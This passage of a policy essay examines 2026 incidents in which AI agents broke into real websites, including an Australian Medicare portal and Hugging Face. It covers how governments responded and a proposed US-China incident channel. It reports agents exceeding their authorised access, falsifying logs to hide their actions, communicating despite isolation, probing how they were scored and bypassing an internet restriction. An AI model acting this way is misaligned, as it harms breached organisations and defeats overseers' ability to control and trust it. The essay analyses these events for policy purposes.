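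In November, the minister for government services, Katy Gallagher, tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament at the request of Senator Fatima Payman. They show that government staff had worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready to. They also cast doubt on the government's early reassurance, given by Marles, that the agent's dealings with three other Australian sites appeared "entirely normal". On one of those sites, which belonged to the Institute of Health and Welfare, the agent had tried to get more than public information, though it did not succeed.

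Australia directed its public demands at OpenAI. There is no sign that it protested to the US government, restricted OpenAI's products or asked the company to stop training its models. It treated the breach as a security failure and a possible crime by a foreign business. This was a sensible response to a minor intrusion that had ended months earlier. Australia is also a close American ally, and nobody suspected Washington of sending the agent.

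Australia's response gives little support to the idea that fear of uncontrolled AI leads quickly to coercion. But Australia had no safety system of its own that would have caught the agent, and it learned of the breach because OpenAI chose to look for it and report it. A government that did not want to rely on such voluntary disclosure might demand access to foreign developers' incident records, which goes much further than asking for a better email address.

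### The other incidents

Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models, suffered the largest of the attacks. *US, China plan AI incident channel*, from the American government's international broadcaster VOA, cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the platform during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they were doing. METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had supposedly isolated them from one another. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how OpenAI was scoring the exercise.

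Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that three Anthropic models broke into real organisations because the company had set up its cybersecurity tests wrongly. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. OpenAI agents also probed US government sites during the summer, according to the Associated Press in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). The United States was both the affected state and OpenAI's home state, so no foreign government had anything to demand.

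| Incident | When it happened | When it became public | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover of a German website | Spring | Early September | Reuters |
| Anthropic's first three breaches | From April | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | 24 September | Australia's prime minister |
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 16 July | Hugging Face |
| Probing of US government sites | Summer | September | OpenAI |

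The public heard about the attack on Hugging Face within days because the company reported it. OpenAI did not establish until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. The other incidents took weeks or months to become public. If an agent had entered and damaged a foreign power grid in June, the victims might have had to respond long before the developer could tell them what had happened.

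The American government issued no binding rule in response to the Australian breach. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. Reuters confirmed in September that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, was investigating several AI companies, but Axios reported that this investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. The White House Accord of September was voluntary. At a summit in Shenzhen in November, President Trump said that the United States opposed anything that would "control or stifle" superintelligence, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports. He also said that people had to watch it and be careful.

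### What the developers' pauses were worth to other governments

The companies did more to restrain their AI work than their government did. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. In late September, OpenAI paused most other training, testing and use of its most capable models with online tools. The Associated Press linked this second pause to the probing of government sites, while the Press Trust of India linked it to an agent that had bypassed a restriction on its internet access on 20 September.

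A pause gives a state that fears an accident better evidence than a promise does, because the company loses money and time while its competitors keep working. It also shows that the company will stop when it finds a problem, which a state would want to know about its rival. But announcing a pause also confirms that the company did not have its systems under control. After OpenAI's August pause, an agent got past a safeguard within a month of the largest run restarting, so a foreign government could reasonably have asked what OpenAI had fixed during the pause.

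The pauses also left every important decision with the companies. OpenAI said it would resume training when it was confident it had added enough safeguards, and it did not need any government's agreement to do so. A foreign government had no obvious way to check that the training had stopped. One company's pause did not bind the others. Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, said his company had delayed a model over safety and security concerns, but implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

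A state that fears a shift in power would also welcome a pause, because it would have time to catch up. China's government could therefore have welcomed OpenAI's decision even if it wasn't worried about accidents.

### Reactions in China, Russia and the European Union

No government seems to have publicly threatened countermeasures against the United States or cut off access to American models over its uncontrolled AI. Russian state media covered the Medicare breach, and Sputnik reminded readers of the Hugging Face attack and the German website, but this was news coverage, not an official protest. The European Union does not appear to have responded publicly to the takeover of the German site, although Germany is its largest member.

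China did threaten countermeasures against the United States in November, but the dispute was over computer chips. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers could rent in overseas data centres. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that China's commerce ministry warned of a response if the two sides could not settle the matter.

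The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, came closer than any Chinese official to calling a rival's AI a danger. He said on 20 November that "dangerous" Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks, and that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay ahead, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. However, he was describing deliberate misuse, and his call to keep the American lead reflects the power-shift motive, supported by a safety argument.

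China's and Russia's public silence is weak evidence that they were unconcerned. They may have complained in private, or wanted to avoid setting a standard that their own developers might later break. China also had little access to OpenAI's services to restrict, since the company does not offer them in mainland China.

### The US–China incident channel

China and the United States had already tried to discuss AI accidents, with little success. In 2024, an American delegation went to Switzerland hoping to talk about runaway AI. The Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that the Chinese delegates dismissed the subject as academic and turned to American export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, thought Beijing naturally saw any American proposal to limit a technology as a trap. Later that year, the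 two countries did agree to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

The Trump administration at first showed little interest in continuing. It changed its mind in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model so good at finding ways into computer systems that it alarmed both governments. By May, American officials were quietly exploring an emergency channel. The talks began before the public knew about any of the year's breaches, and the initial concern was as much about giving hackers a powerful tool as about an AI that nobody could control.

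The United States and China held their first formal exchange on AI in September, as part of their trade negotiations, according to a Chinese commerce ministry announcement reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). On 25 September, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue on "super intelligence" and a channel for communicating about incidents. The Chinese government confirmed both the next day but called the subject AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which otherwise differ little. The next exchange was due by November.

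Neither statement defined an incident, and experts disagreed about what should count. In VOA's report on the channel, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggested counting an AI agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that closed a hospital. The Medicare breach would have met Triolo's threshold if the website had been Chinese, but probably not Chan's.

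The lower threshold would produce many trivial reports, but exchanging them would be useful. Officials who had exchanged 20 reports about minor breaches would know whom to call and what evidence the other side accepts, and would have some idea of how honest it had been. *Before the first AI crisis*, by Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, makes a similar point in its title, that Washington and Beijing "need a habit of talking".

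A commentary by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state television, went into more detail than either government. The commentary, republished in Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, says the two sides should first agree on which kinds of model behaviour count as a serious loss of control. It also says both governments should learn immediately when a model escapes or its developers lose control of it, and that the rules should specify which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens to a side that fails to report. The commentary is not official policy, but its author had spoken to people involved in the Chinese negotiations, who said that lack of time had pushed the specific questions back to November. Two years earlier, according to the Americans, Chinese delegates had considered the same danger almost theoretical.

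Such a channel can only be as fast as the companies that report incidents to their governments. Triolo pointed out that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. OpenAI had a record of the Medicare breach for at least 29 days before it told the affected agency. If the agent had entered a Chinese ministry instead, American officials could have had a hotline throughout August without knowing there was a breach to report.

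### What happened by December

On 10 November, Bessent said that the channel would let either side promptly warn the other about serious incidents and that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

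Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always take part in major military decisions that use AI. No written statement included this agreement, and it concerns each side's own armed forces, so it would not help with an agent that escaped from a company's laboratory. A remark by Xi, reported by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, was more relevant to that problem. According to Xinhua's account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control".

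The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the next round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November. No report that it took place seems to have appeared by early December. It may have happened quietly, or the governments may have postponed it because of the dispute over chips. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published in the Chinese magazine Caixin, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri suggested a more ambitious subject for the talks, which was what developers must do before they release a system. This would bring the dialogue closer to preventing accidents, whereas the channel would only be used to report them.

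Relations between the American and Chinese armed forces were improving at the same time. Their officials met for two days in Washington in early November to discuss crisis communications, and discussed unsafe encounters at sea later that month in Shanghai. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) adds that a written understanding on preventing accidents was progressing slowly, partly because American officials disagreed about it. These contacts could matter in an AI emergency, since the armed forces would probably be among the first to suspect a deliberate attack.

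### What a harder test would look like

Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, says that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government could assure the other that it was not making a deliberate attack. Participants in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise faced much the same problem.

A government's claim that a breach was an accident could be much more believable if it comes before the victim notices the breach. Suppose that somebody using American servers has broken into a Chinese hospital network, and that Chinese analysts see only a 10 per cent chance that an AI agent did it by accident. They call the hotline, and the Americans say it was an accident. If the Americans would say so in 80 per cent of real accidents and, as an excuse, in 60 per cent of deliberate attacks, the chance of an accident rises only to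 about 13 per cent. Now suppose that the Americans had called before anyone in China noticed the intrusion. If they would do so in half of all accidents but in only 2 per cent of deliberate attacks, the chance rises to about 74 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show why a government should want its companies to find and report such breaches before the victims do.

OpenAI was very slow to warn Services Australia about the Medicare breach, but it did so before any Australian agency had noticed. In a harder case, the agent would still be running when the victim found it, people would be dying, and the developer would be unable to stop the agent or unwilling to admit that it was its own. The victim would also be a rival with reason to expect an attack. Governments might then consider using force, which Australia never had to do.

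Even that would test how states respond after an accident, while preventive action means acting on a warning. OpenAI nearly gave governments such a warning with GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits, and Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the release. If OpenAI had released it and the test results had leaked, other governments would have had to decide whether to plead, offer help, threaten or do something worse.
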